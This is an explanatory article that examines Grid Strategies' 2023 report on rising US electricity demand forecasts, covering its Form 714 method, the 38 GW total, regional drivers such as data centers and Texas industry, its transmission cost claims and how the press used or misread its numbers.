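# Grid Strategies' 2023 report "The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over"

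## What did the report measure, and how did it reach 38 gigawatts?

*The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, a 29-slide report by John D. Wilson and Zach Zimmerman, measures how much US electricity planners expected demand to grow over the following five years. Grid Strategies, a consultancy in Washington, DC, published it on December 12, 2023. Wilson and Zimmerman added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators had filed that year with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. A grid operator runs the transmission system for many utilities at once. By their count, planners expected peak demand to grow by 38 gigawatts (GW) through 2028. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Forecasts filed the previous year had shown much less growth, and Wilson and Zimmerman attributed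 the increase mainly to new data centers and factories.

### Two flat decades

Load is the electricity that customers draw from the grid. In the US it grew by an average of 8.8% a year in the 1950s, when households were buying new appliances, and by 7.4% in the 1960s, as air conditioning spread. At 7.4% a year, demand doubles in under ten years. Growth slowed in every decade after that, to 2.4% in the 1990s, 0.7% in the 2000s and 0.6% in the 2010s. At 0.6% a year, doubling takes more than a century. These averages come from Gramlich (2024), *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, a slide deck with the same title as the report, which Grid Strategies' founder and president, Rob Gramlich, prepared for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The 2025 edition of the report, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), puts growth in total annual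 consumption at 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s.

The economy and the population kept growing in those years, and people kept adding electrical devices. Gramlich describes power demand as "a race between efficiency and new uses of electricity", and for about two decades efficiency nearly kept up. He names the two flat decades after light bulbs, compact fluorescents for the 2000s and LEDs for the 2010s. An LED gives as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb but uses about 9 watts, so a household could add a television and a few chargers without drawing more power than before. Gramlich notes that energy use in New England has fallen since 2005, because efficiency improved and because customers installed their own solar panels and took less power from the grid. Replacing an old bulb lowers demand only once, so the offset presumably weakens as fewer old bulbs remain.

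Planners came to expect demand to keep growing slowly. Their forecasts over the decade before the report averaged about 0.5% growth a year, according to summaries that Wilson and Zimmerman took from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. In *The Era of Flat Power Demand Is Over* (2023), a RealClearWire op-ed published the week after the report's release, Gramlich and a co-author wrote that infrastructure planning had needed little attention while demand was not growing.

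### Who wrote it, and who paid

Grid Strategies was founded in 2017. According to the firm's *The Team*, it works to integrate clean energy into the grid "at lowest cost and as fast as possible". Gramlich had previously been a senior economist at PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, and an adviser to a FERC chairman, before running transmission policy for the American Wind Energy Association. Gramlich also co-founded Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (ACEG), which campaigns for a larger high-capacity transmission network and uses Grid Strategies as a consultant.

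Wilson joined Grid Strategies in 2023, after twelve years at the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, and four at another consultancy. The firm says he has testified in more than 50 regulatory proceedings on electric and gas utilities. Zimmerman had worked for the Minnesota House's energy and climate committee and wrote a master's thesis on transmission planning in the Pacific Northwest.

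The Connected Grid Initiative sponsored the report and its successors, according to Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports*. Wilson's CV lists the client under the initiative's earlier name, the Clean Grid Initiative. The initiative launched in 2022 to pool philanthropic money for expanding US transmission, and the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation gave it $4.5 million in 2023, according to the foundation's *Transitioning to Clean Energy Requires Rebuilding the Electricity Grid*. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Multiplier*, lists another $1.5 million from April 2023.

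Multiplier, which hosts the initiative, described its goals under the old name in *Clean Grid Initiative* as enabling a doubling of the US transmission grid and a switch to 100% carbon-free power by 2035. Its newer page, *Connected Grid Initiative*, lists targets of increasing planned grid capacity by more than 50% by 2030 and at least doubling capacity by 2050. The newer page omits the deadline for carbon-free power and emphasizes reliability, affordability and economic growth.

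The report calls for more transmission lines, the fund that paid for it wants them built, and the founder of the firm that produced it helped start a coalition for the same cause. That is a good reason to read the recommendations as advocacy, but a weaker reason to doubt the total, because utilities and grid operators supplied the underlying numbers and anyone can look them up. In slides on its own 2023 assessment, NERC also described a sharp rise in demand forecasts since 2022. NERC gets its figures from the industry too, so the agreement supports the report's arithmetic but doesn't show whether the planners' forecasts were right.

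### From Form 714 to a national total

Demand can mean either peak demand or energy use. Peak demand is the highest demand in a season or a year, measured in gigawatts (GW). Energy use is the amount of electricity customers consume over a period, measured in watt-hours. A region needs enough power plants and lines to meet its peak, and its energy use determines how much they run. A data center that draws 0.1 GW around the clock adds 0.1 GW to the peak and 876 gigawatt-hours to the year's energy use. Air conditioners that together draw 0.1 GW for the 300 hottest hours of the year add just as much to the peak but only 30 gigawatt-hours of energy use. Engineers express this difference as a load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is about 60% for the US system, according to the 2025 edition, and 82% for large data centers in the Virginia territory of the utility Dominion.

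The report used data from FERC's Form 714. Utilities and grid operators file the form once a year for each planning area, the territory where one of them forecasts demand and plans supply. They report the area's demand and their forecasts of its summer peak, winter peak and energy use. Gramlich and his co-author say the total covers more than 60 planning areas. FERC had published the latest filings by early fall 2023. The filings take some work to use, and Wilson and Zimmerman credit Catalyst Cooperative, a group that cleans up public energy data, with putting the recent ones into an accessible format.

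Grid Strategies found numerous errors in the forecasts, including figures in the wrong units. As far as the firm could tell, FERC does not check the forecasts for accuracy. A single unit error can greatly distort the national total. If a utility with a 5 GW peak entered the figure in kilowatts instead of megawatts, it would appear to need 5,000 GW, about six times the demand of the whole country.

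Overlapping planning areas were harder to deal with. Some lie inside others, so a utility's load can appear in both its own filing and its grid operator's. FERC publishes no official national total that corrects for this. The Grid Strategies staff decided case by case which filings to count, using what they call "professional judgement". The national table in the slides names ten planning areas and combines the rest in a single line. Someone who repeated the calculation from the same forms could therefore get a slightly different number without making a mistake.

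Then they added up the summer peaks. Planning areas do not all peak in the same hour, so the sum is higher than national demand would be at any one moment. This hardly affects comparisons between one year's filings and the next.

Wilson and Zimmerman chose the summer peak because peak demand bears most directly on the need for transmission, and because nationally the summer peak is larger than the winter one. They warned that this choice could hide problems with winter peaks and with energy supply. It also produced a smaller percentage increase than winter peak or energy use would have. According to the next edition, *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2024), between the same two rounds of filings, 2022 and 2023, the forecast for 2029 rose by 2.2% for summer peak, 2.6% for winter peak and 4.1% for energy use.

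The report compiles other people's forecasts, and Gramlich told the trade outlet Utility Dive that it was probably the first such compilation to cover the whole country. Grid Strategies did not model the economy or the data center business itself, and Gramlich said at the time that it was too early to tell whether load would grow by 1% a year, 3% or more. The compiled forecasts rely on different assumptions. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, assumes average weather in its reliability forecast and counts only customers who have committed to connect. Arizona Public Service and Portland General Electric allow for a hotter climate, which most utilities did not yet do.

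### Did the forecast nearly double?

In their 2022 filings, planners forecast a national summer peak of 835.1 GW in 2028. In their 2023 filings, they raised that forecast by 17.4 GW, or 2.1%, to 852.5 GW.

The gap between the two forecasts looks bigger when the starting level is subtracted from each. If 38 GW of growth leads to 852.5 GW, the starting level in 2023 was about 814 GW. The newer forecast therefore implies growth of 4.7% over five years, while the older one, which ends at 835.1 GW, implies growth of about 21 GW, or 2.6%. "The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over" gives both percentages in its executive summary and states that planners had "nearly doubled" the five-year forecast. Growth is small compared with the total, so a small percentage change in the endpoint causes a large percentage change in growth.

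How near to double depends on which pair of figures one picks, and Grid Strategies has published several.

| Measure | 2022 filings | 2023 filings | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast summer peak in 2028 | 835.1 GW | 852.5 GW | 2.1% |
| Cumulative five-year growth | 2.6% | 4.7% | 81% |
| Annual growth rate, in the report's chart | 0.58% | 0.93% | 60% |
| Annual growth rate, in the report's text | 0.63% | 0.93% | 48% |
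| Five-year growth, as restated in the 2024 edition | 23 GW | 39 GW | 70% |
| Five-year growth, as restated in the 2025 edition | 24 GW | 38 GW | 58% |

The annual figures are compound annual growth rates, the steady yearly rates that would produce the given totals. The figures for the 2023 filings are consistent, since growth of 0.93% a year for five years takes 814 GW to about 852.5 GW. But the 0.58% annual rate for the 2022 filings compounds to 2.9% over five years, more than the 2.6% in the summary.

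The report does not explain the gap, but the chart probably measures each forecast from its own starting point, while the summary measures both from the 2023 one. Growth of 0.58% a year that ends at 835.1 GW must begin at about 811 GW, some 3 GW below the starting level in the 2023 filings. By the chart's method, the 2022 filings contained about 24 GW of growth, which is the figure in the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition notes that the baseline "varies across the forecasts". Its figures of 23 and 39 GW also differ slightly because they cover 2024 to 2029, and the 2025 edition shifts the period by another year.

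If that reconstruction is right, about 3 GW of the 17.4 GW revision was a higher starting level and about 14 GW was faster growth afterwards. This doesn't affect the 38 GW figure, but "nearly doubled" counts the whole revision as growth. Measured from the starting points planners had at the time, the forecast of five-year growth rose by about 60%, so "up by more than half" would have been safer.

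The 0.63% in the text, which Wilson and Zimmerman describe as rising "by about 50%" to 0.93%, is probably left over from an earlier calculation, since Gramlich was still using 0.58% a year later. A chart in the appendix puts national five-year growth at 4.8% instead of 4.7%, a difference small enough to be rounding. The comparison to the flat years needs more care, because the 0.5% that planners had long expected is a ten-year rate from NERC, while the 0.9% that Wilson and Zimmerman set beside it covers five years. If planners expected the new factories and data centers to arrive early in the decade, the same forecast would show a higher rate over five years than over ten.

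Grid Strategies posted an addendum on December 18, six days after releasing the report. The addendum apparently did not change the headline figure, since later editions still put the growth in the 2023 filings at 38 or 39 GW.

### Why the authors thought 38 GW was too low

Wilson and Zimmerman called their total "likely an underestimate", mostly because the forecasts behind it were old. Planners had generally prepared the 2023 filings early that year or in late 2022. MISO and SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, rely on their member utilities' forecasts, some of which may have dated from mid-2022. Those utilities may also have left out a large new customer when it was unclear which of them would serve it.

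By December several utilities had already raised their forecasts. Duke Energy had announced another gigawatt of growth in the Carolinas in November. The chief executive of the Tennessee Valley Authority had told its board to expect at least 2 GW more growth than the authority had filed, and Georgia Power had added nearly 4 GW. Together these would raise the 38 GW total to roughly 45 GW, though the sum is imprecise because Georgia Power's figure is for the winter peak. Based on a Boston Consulting Group projection, the authors also thought the forecasts for MISO and California were missing 3 to 5 GW of data center growth. They expected the totals to rise as more utilities began to allow for hotter summers and extreme weather.

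All of these corrections raise the number. The report does not list factors that could lower it, such as projects that developers never finish, or that they propose to several utilities while intending to build only one. It does note that Duke cut the full demand it expected from each very large site by 30% to 60% to allow for uncertainty and double counting, but it does not estimate how a similar discount would change the national figure.

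Grid Strategies expected the 2024 filings to show a higher national growth rate, and thought planners might add tens of gigawatts to their near-term forecasts within several months.

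## Where was demand expected to grow, and why?

Ten planning areas account for the whole rise in the national forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 filings, they raised their forecasts of 2028 summer peak demand by a total of 18 GW, while the combined forecast for the rest of the country fell by 0.6 GW. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, contributed almost a third of the increase. The table shows the revisions Wilson and Zimmerman calculated and the main reasons they found in planners' documents.

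| Planning area | Change in 2028 forecast | Planners' main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | +5.5 GW (6.6%) | Industrial sites, crypto mining |
| PJM (New Jersey to Illinois) | +3.0 GW (2.0%) | Data centers |
| SPP (central plains) | +3.0 GW (5.2%) | None published |
| Duke Energy (Carolinas) | +2.0 GW (5.9%) | Data centers, vehicle and battery plants |
| Georgia Power | +1.0 GW (6.4%) | Data centers and factories, with no breakdown |
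| NYISO (New York) | +1.0 GW (3.2%) | Data centers, hydrogen plants |
| Arizona Public Service | +0.9 GW (10.9%) | Data centers, industrial sites |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | +0.6 GW (2.0%) | Confidential |
| CAISO (most of California) | +0.5 GW (1.1%) | Electrification |
| Puget Sound Energy (Seattle area) | +0.5 GW (10.7%) | Unclear |
| All others | −0.6 GW (−0.2%) | |

The amount by which an area raised its forecast can differ a lot from the growth it expected. New York's grid operator raised its forecast by 1 GW but expected its peak to grow by just 0.16% a year, or about a quarter of a gigawatt over five years. It expected efficiency and customers' own generation to offset most of the new load. California's planners raised their forecast by 0.5 GW but expected growth of 1.25% a year, or about 3 GW, most of which they had already forecast the year before. ERCOT and PJM each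 expected nearly 7 GW of growth, together more than a third of the national 38 GW.

Form 714 gives planners' numbers but not their reasons, so Wilson and Zimmerman read planning documents for eight of the ten areas, plus MISO and Portland General Electric, and asked forecasters at most of them for more detail. According to the planners, large new customers were the main reason in six areas, which added 13.4 GW of the 18 GW. Electrification explains California's 0.5 GW. The remaining 4.1 GW, in SPP, TVA and Puget Sound Energy, has no clear public explanation. The planners' accounts therefore directly support the claim that data centers and factories drove the revision, but only for about three quarters of it. Wilson and Zimmerman did not try to divide the 38 GW by cause, and the planners' documents don't contain enough information to do so.

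### Data centers

The report's national figures for data centers come from market studies. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) projected that US data centers would increase their energy use from 126 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillion watt-hours) to 335 TWh by 2030, and their demand from 17 GW to 45 GW. It attributed only 2 GW of the 28 GW increase in demand, about 7%, to generative AI, which produces text and images.

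BCG thought generative AI might add another 7 GW by 2030, which would raise data centers' share of US electricity use from 2.5% to 7.5%. *Data centers projected to strain electric grid*, a short summary of the BCG analysis by the nonprofit SSTI, appears to use this higher case. It puts data center use at about 390 TWh in 2030 and attributes about 70 TWh of the 260 TWh increase to generative AI. Even in this case, other computing accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth. Wilson and Zimmerman wrote that AI was "supercharging" the growth of data centers, which is a stronger claim than BCG's base case supports.

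BCG projected 13 GW of data center growth over five years. The equipment maker Schneider Electric projected 9 GW because it expected further gains in efficiency. If the filings had included all of this growth, data centers would account for a quarter to a third of the 38 GW. Wilson and Zimmerman's estimate of the load missing from the MISO and California forecasts relies on BCG's regional figures. BCG divided existing capacity among regions by the number of data centers in each, which gives a small server building the same weight as a huge campus. California's own forecasters expected less than 0.3 GW of growth from data centers in Silicon Valley, which is further evidence against the estimate for that state.

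The evidence is much better in northern Virginia, which lies within PJM. Loudoun County, known as "Data Center Alley", is the center of the world's largest data center market. The state's economic development agency counted about 150 hyperscale data centers in Virginia, the very large kind that serve companies such as Amazon and Google. That was more than 35% of the known world total. The local utility, Dominion, had connected 75 data centers since 2019, with an eventual capacity of 3 GW, or an average of 40 megawatts (MW) each.

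Data centers take several years to reach full load because operators install servers gradually. Dominion expected these 75 sites to reach full capacity within three to five years. Dominion's data center load had been growing by about 0.5 GW a year for three years, so perhaps half of the 3 GW had already been added. The rest would come from buildings already connected to the grid, which makes the forecast safer than one based on announcements.

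PJM warned that data centers in several areas could use up all the transmission system's spare capacity. Canary Media reporter Jeff St. John wrote in *Suddenly, US electricity demand is spiking. Can the grid keep up?* that power was already short in Loudoun County, and that some data center operators and regulators had proposed running backup diesel generators to cover the gaps. Other utilities in PJM expected growth too. One site in Frederick, Maryland, could need 800 MW, as much as twenty average data centers in Dominion's territory.

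In Oregon, Portland General Electric's industrial customers increased their electricity use by 10.6% in 2022 and by 8.3% in the first quarter of 2023. In July 2023 the utility raised its five-year growth forecast from 275 MW to 525 MW, citing data centers and other industry. It expected residential and commercial load to decline slightly, because efficiency would more than offset the added demand from electric cars and heating.

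### Texas

ERCOT's demand forecast for 2028 rose from 83.6 GW to 89.1 GW. Wilson and Zimmerman attribute the rise to 7.4 GW of new large loads, split about equally between industrial facilities and "large flexible loads", which are commonly cryptocurrency miners. Miners run computers around the clock to earn digital currency, but they can switch off within minutes when electricity prices make mining unprofitable.

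That flexibility greatly reduces how much the miners add to the forecast peak. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2023) added 700 MW of flexible load a year from 2023 to 2027 to the 1,500 MW already running, bringing the total to about 5,000 MW. It counted only 10% of this load toward the summer peak, because the miners had drawn about that share during the 2022 peaks, so the 5,000 MW adds about 500 MW to the forecast peak. The industrial facilities, at a little under 4,000 MW, count in full.

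So only a little over 4 GW of the 7.4 GW went into the peak forecast that Grid Strategies used for its national total. Nearly all of that 4 GW was industrial, and ERCOT's examples of large industrial load are liquefied natural gas plants, oil and gas exploration and chemical processing. Data centers therefore contributed little to the largest regional revision in the report, and AI contributed even less. Wilson and Zimmerman mention in a note that ERCOT's peak does not fully include flexible loads, but their headline for Texas is still a "7.4 GW Spike in New Large Loads".

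The effect of cryptocurrency miners is clearer in ERCOT's forecast of energy use than in its forecast of peak demand. ERCOT expected annual energy use to rise by 16% between 2023 and 2028, from 445 to 516 TWh, and the summer peak to rise by 8%. Miners who run for most of the year and switch off on the hottest afternoons would produce such a gap.

Large sites also make forecasts jump. ERCOT's basic model predicts the number of homes, businesses and industrial sites from population, housing and employment, then estimates how much electricity they will use in average weather. A new gas plant or mining site hardly shows up in such data, so forecasters add it by hand when they learn of it. They used to have years of warning. In *Integrating Large Flexible Loads While Maintaining Grid Reliability*, a presentation for ERCOT, Springer (2023) said that traditional industrial customers took three years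 or more to connect, while the current wave of miners and data centers took months.

Much of the 5.5 GW revision in Texas brought ERCOT's forecast back to about where it had been in 2020. Demand in Texas was already growing before the revision. Its summer peak rose by 2.0% a year from 2013 to 2022, faster than the 1.1% a year that ERCOT forecast in 2023 for the period through 2032. Most of the forecast growth came early, at about 1.6% a year until 2028 and 0.5% afterwards.

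Demand peaked at 85.6 GW in the summer of 2023, above the 82.3 GW that ERCOT had forecast for the year. Weather alone could explain the difference, because ERCOT had calculated that a repeat of the very hot summer of 2011 would bring a peak of 85.7 GW.

### Factories and the $630 billion

Wilson and Zimmerman put "$630 Billion in Near-Term Investment" at the top of their executive summary. The figure combines $481 billion in industrial and manufacturing commitments that companies had announced since 2021 with a market forecast that data center growth would exceed $150 billion through 2028.

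The $481 billion comes from the November 2023 version of a White House website that tracked private companies' announcements. The White House's *State Fact Sheets* (2023) had put such commitments at over $435 billion in March. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Catalyzed $1 Trillion in New U.S. Private Sector* (2024) distinguishes announced plans from actual investment. The $481 billion counts announced plans, and as St. John noted, some of the proposed factories and data centers may never be built. The report cites several market studies for the $150 billion but doesn't make clear which one supplied the figure or what spending it covers.

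Dollar amounts are also a poor guide to electricity demand. The Department of Energy had counted more than 200 new factories for transportation and clean energy since August 2022, worth over $100 billion, so most of the $481 billion was for something else. In the White House's 2024 breakdown, when the total had passed $1 trillion, semiconductors and electronics accounted for $446 billion, and electric vehicles and batteries for $182 billion. Yet Wilson and Zimmerman describe the industrial load in the forecasts as mainly battery and car plants, so planners apparently did not expect the industry with the most investment to add the most load. The $630 billion shows that companies had big plans, but it can't be converted into gigawatts.

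Federal policy was one reason for the plans. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidized clean energy and favored products made in the US, and the CHIPS and Science Act of the same year subsidized semiconductor plants. Gramlich told Utility Dive that such efforts "appear to be having an effect". The new factories were concentrated in the Southeast, in MISO's territory (especially Michigan and Indiana), and in Arizona and Nevada. By 2023, forecasts for Georgia, the Carolinas and Arizona had begun to include load from these factories.

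In 2021 Duke Energy forecast little demand growth in the Carolinas between 2024 and 2028. By late November 2023 it expected peak demand to grow about eight times as much by 2030 as it had projected in 2022, according to Business North Carolina's *Energy demand soaring at unprecedented rate, Duke Energy says*. The projects behind the change included a $5.9 billion Toyota battery plant, a $5 billion Wolfspeed chip plant and about a dozen others. The larger ones needed between 150 MW and 1 GW each, and some would run more than 90% of the time.

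Duke discounted each site's demand by 30% to 60%, so a plant that would need 500 MW at full operation would enter its forecast at 200 to 350 MW. ERCOT assumed that its large industrial projects would open on schedule. New York's forecast of large loads through 2028 was about equal to the 890 MW that developers had requested, which suggests little or no discount. The national total adds these forecasts together, but a gigawatt of new industry in the Carolinas is probably a safer forecast than a gigawatt in Texas or New York.

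Duke also raised its planning reserve margin, the capacity it holds above its expected peak, from 17% to 22%, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Duke's Carbon Plan/ Integrated Resource Plan is Imminent, Here's What to Expect* (2023). One reason was a larger allowance for errors in the load forecast. On a peak of about 36 GW, the five-point increase comes to 1.8 GW, nearly as much as the 2 GW revision.

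**Georgia Power.** The 1 GW in the table excludes the nearly 4 GW of winter demand that the utility added to its forecast in October 2023. Georgia Power (2023) forecast about 6,600 MW of growth through 2030 when it announced the new plan, up from the 400 MW it had forecast in January 2022. Some individual projects exceeded 1,000 MW, and many would run day and night.

Staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the utility, testified that the increase came mainly from new large customers that had chosen Georgia Power. Such customers can choose among suppliers in Georgia, so a project that Georgia Power wins adds to the national total only if the supplier in the state that lost the project had not already counted it.

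The utility Arizona Public Service expected data centers and other large commercial and industrial customers to add about 1.8 GW of demand by 2028, an increase of more than 20% in five years. It warned that these customers would use up its existing transmission capacity before the end of the decade. Hotter summers also raised its forecast. It expected electric cars to add demand too, but mostly in the 2030s.

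### Electrification and hydrogen

Most planners expected electrification, the replacement of fuel-burning vehicles and heating systems with electric ones, to happen slowly. Households replace cars and furnaces one at a time, so forecasters can anticipate the change and rarely need to add a gigawatt to their forecasts in one year. ERCOT expected electric vehicles to add 900 MW to its peak-hour demand in 2029. Duke left its near-term forecast for vehicle charging unchanged in 2023, while doubling its additions for large sites.

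California was the exception among the areas with large revisions. The California Energy Commission, which prepares CAISO's forecast, attributed the increase to the state's efforts to move transportation and buildings from fossil fuels to electricity, including new regulations. Most of the effect of these policies would come later. St. John cites an analysis in which the utility Southern California Edison projected that statewide demand would grow by about 60% through 2045. In New York, electric heating raised the winter forecast much more than the summer one, so a report based on summer peaks captured little of the increase.

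Hydrogen was the most speculative of the four causes. Producers can make it by splitting water with electricity, and the Inflation Reduction Act offered them a tax credit of up to $3 a kilogram. In October 2023 the Department of Energy also selected seven regional hydrogen hubs to receive $7 billion. US plants using this method had a capacity of 67 MW in May 2023, but developers had announced or planned another 3.6 GW, more than fifty times as much. Almost 2 GW of that was in Texas.

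Of the forecasts Wilson and Zimmerman reviewed, only New York's explicitly included hydrogen plants, and it included just two. Hydrogen therefore explains very little of the 38 GW. Wilson and Zimmerman included hydrogen in the report because they thought it could become a major factor in later forecasts.

### Missing load and missing reasons

SPP's 3 GW revision was as large as PJM's, but SPP had published no analysis of the reasons. Its peak had grown by 10% since 2019, which made a higher forecast unsurprising but didn't show which customers would account for the growth. TVA treated information about its load forecast as confidential. Georgia Power named the kinds of customers it expected but kept their relative contributions secret. Puget Sound Energy had published a forecast in July 2022 that included a warmer climate and more electric vehicles, but that forecast roughly matched the utility's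 2022 filing, and Wilson and Zimmerman could not find out why the 2023 filing was higher.

MISO had the opposite problem, as its forecast barely changed despite many signs of new load. Its forecast for 2028 rose by only 0.3%, from 132.1 GW to 132.5 GW, and it was the only region where the expected growth rate fell. MISO's members can request expedited reviews to start urgent transmission projects ahead of the normal planning cycle. The number of these reviews for projects to connect new load had more than quadrupled since 2020 and almost doubled in the past year. MISO's head of transmission planning said members expected large additions from industry, data centers and hydrogen plants.

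Wilson and Zimmerman traced the mismatch to how MISO made its forecast. MISO had updated a 2019 forecast to reflect electrification but had not added new large loads, and its members' own figures could lag. The number of reviews isn't enough to estimate how much power the new customers would use, but MISO's scenarios give some idea of the range. Its filed forecast implied about 1 GW of growth over five years, while its most aggressive scenario had additional growth of about 10%, or 13 GW.

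## What did the report urge, and how did the press and officials use it?

Wilson and Zimmerman argued that the grid was not ready for the growth that planners expected, and that power lines between regions would be the cheapest way to prepare it. National newspapers reported their growth figures within three months. Most of the later coverage left out the argument about power lines, and several writers misread the numbers.

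### The case for transmission

New customers can be ready for power before the plants and lines to supply them are built. Wilson and Zimmerman wrote that it may take only one or two years to connect new load, but more than four to bring a new power plant online and even longer to build a line between regions. St. John said a new line could take a decade or longer. Ben Fowke, then interim chief executive of American Electric Power (AEP), which owns the country's largest transmission system, told a Senate committee that large new customers typically expected power within one to three years (*Statement of Ben Fowke*, 2024).

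Wilson and Zimmerman wrote that developers had plenty of power plants in development, but that technical reviews designed for an earlier era were holding up many of them. A region whose load grew faster than its generation would have to import power at peak times, but the existing links between regions were weak. They warned that such regions could miss out on new factories and data centers.

Line construction had also slowed, from an average of 1,700 miles of new high-voltage lines a year in the first half of the 2010s to 645 miles a year in the second half. Wilson and Zimmerman give no source for these figures. Flat demand probably explains part of the drop. Cy McGeady of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in CSIS's *Electric Demand Growth and a New Strategic Lens* that large long-term investments are hard to justify when demand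 barely grows. The drop therefore doesn't show that the industry was unable to build more. MISO, for example, was already advancing a $9.1 billion expansion plan, potentially its largest ever.

Wilson and Zimmerman also cited a decline in investor-owned utilities' spending on transmission to serve new load, from $9.2 billion in 2021 to $8.8 billion in 2023. A drop of about 4% before inflation is weak evidence that the grid is in trouble.

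Grid Strategies' main economic claim is that transmission lines cost far less than power plants. It wrote that serving new factories and data centers from new plants nearby could take "billions of dollars per GW of new load", while capacity delivered over interregional lines would probably cost less than $300 million per GW. It thought transmission could save tens of billions of dollars on the 38 GW as a whole. That follows from the unit costs, since 38 GW would cost $11.4 billion at $300 million per GW and $76 billion at $2 billion per GW. But Grid Strategies doesn't show how it arrived at either unit cost, or specify which regions the lines would connect or how long they would be. The only source on those slides is spending tables from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned utilities, which Grid Strategies used for the spending totals.

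Fowke estimated that the power plants needed to serve the growth he expected from AI, half of it with gas and half with wind and solar, could cost more than $300 billion. That estimate is plausible, since the growth averages about 74 GW, which works out to roughly $4 billion per GW of average demand.

The $300 million is harder to accept as an alternative to that cost, because a line doesn't generate electricity. It can replace a plant that a region needs for a few peak hours a year, if a neighboring region has power to spare in those hours. But a data center that runs around the clock needs energy all year, and some plant has to generate it. Wilson and Zimmerman claimed only that a better-connected grid would need less new generation. Their $300 million is best read as the price of extra reliability at peak times, so it isn't comparable to the full cost of a plant that also supplies energy.

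If interregional lines take longer to build than power plants, few could open in time to serve the load that planners expected by 2028. Gramlich (2025), in *Testimony of Rob Gramlich*, partly addressed this problem by telling senators that grid operators can add capacity quickly by upgrading existing routes. Such upgrades made up about 90% of the first round of MISO's long-range plan. However, that plan covers lines within MISO, and the $300 million figure is for lines between regions.

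Grid Strategies and its sponsor have an interest in transmission, which matters more for the $300 million figure than for the demand forecast because readers have to take the figure on trust. The firm had published at least two other reports on transmission in 2023.

Wilson and Zimmerman asked for changes in "policy and practice" but listed few. Gramlich was more specific in the RealClearWire op-ed he wrote with Tom Hassenboehler, an adviser to the Electricity Customer Alliance. They wanted governments and utilities to speed up permits and grid connections, encourage customers to shift demand away from peak hours, and reform the rules that restrict investment in transmission.

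### The press coverage

The trade press covered the report first. RTO Insider's *Grid Planners Predict Sharp Increase in Load Growth* (2023) appeared on the day of the release, with the jump from 2.6% to 4.7% in its subheading. Utility Dive published an article the same week that repeated the $300 million figure without an outside opinion on it. Urgent Communications reprinted that article under its original headline, *U.S. electricity-load growth forecast jumps 81%, led by data centers, industry*.

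Utility Dive also quoted Simon Mahan, who ran the Southern Renewable Energy Association. He called the report "shocking" and found it somewhat ironic that utilities might respond by building fossil-fuel plants or keeping old ones open when many of the new customers wanted clean power. The New York Times focused on the same conflict three months later.

St. John's December article for Canary Media gave the fullest account of the transmission argument. Gramlich told him that planning infrastructure was the main reason to track demand, and that grid operators' recent expansion plans probably assumed too little growth. St. John added a climate argument, citing studies that found the US must double or triple its transmission capacity to reach a zero-carbon grid by 2035. He also wrote that expanding the grid is far more efficient than building plants near the load, but gave no figures.

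The Financial Times followed, apparently in January 2024, with *Resurgent US electricity demand sparks power grid warnings* by Smyth and Xiao. The article credited Grid Strategies, reported its percentages correctly, and quoted Wilson, who named industrial projects as the largest driver of demand. But it focused on the risk of outages and relied mainly on Jim Robb, the head of NERC. Robb also wanted more transmission, along with more gas plants, at least in the short term. The article omitted the comparison between the cost of lines and plants.

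On March 7, The Washington Post published Evan Halper's "Amid explosive demand, America is running out of power", which the Press Herald in Maine reprinted. Halper credited Grid Strategies twice, for the near doubling and for the warning that some regions could miss out on economic development. He called AI a major factor in the rising demand and gave crypto mining several paragraphs. He discussed transmission lines mainly as a political problem. Maryland officials, for example, were protesting a $5.2 billion plan that could leave the state's customers paying for lines to data centers in Virginia.

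The New York Times article of March 14, which WRAL TechWire also ran as *A New Surge in Power Use Is Threatening U.S. Climate Goals*, attributed the 38 GW figure to Grid Strategies and quoted Wilson saying that everyone was "getting caught flat-footed". The article overstated the growth by comparing it to adding another California to the grid, since 38 GW is about three quarters of the 2028 peak that planners forecast for CAISO, which covers most of the state.

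The Times focused mostly on how utilities would meet the demand. Utilities in five southeastern states were proposing dozens of gas plants, and the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted at least 33 GW of gas projects across the region. Critics told the Times that regulated utilities favor such plants partly because they earn a profit on what they build. The same incentive could make a utility welcome a high demand forecast, which is a reason for caution about the filings behind the 38 GW. The Times also reported that the industry had completed 251 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, far below the 645 miles in the report. Halper's figure was just under 1,000 miles a year, so the three counts probably use different definitions.

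Fortune's coverage departed most from the report. In *The U.S. could need the equivalent of 40 new nuclear plants*, Ivanova (2024) blamed new demand on AI, crypto mining and cannabis farms, which need intense lighting. Wilson and Zimmerman don't mention cannabis and treated AI as only one of several causes. Ivanova also left out their argument for transmission.

### Misread numbers

Most of the errors came from mixing up the level of demand, its growth over five years and its growth in a single year.

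St. John compared the five-year growth figures of 2.6% and 4.7% with the 0.5% *annual* growth that planners had forecast over the past decade, and called the new figures far higher. The comparable annual rate was 0.93%, a little under twice the old one, but a reader would conclude from St. John's comparison that the rate had risen about ninefold.

At the end of 2023, an energy market newsletter, Acumen's *Weekly Power Outlet US*, told readers that US load would grow by 4.7% "next year". The 4.7% was a five-year figure. The newsletter then cited PJM's new forecast of 2.4% a year, which was more than two and a half times the national annual rate but looked modest next to 4.7%.

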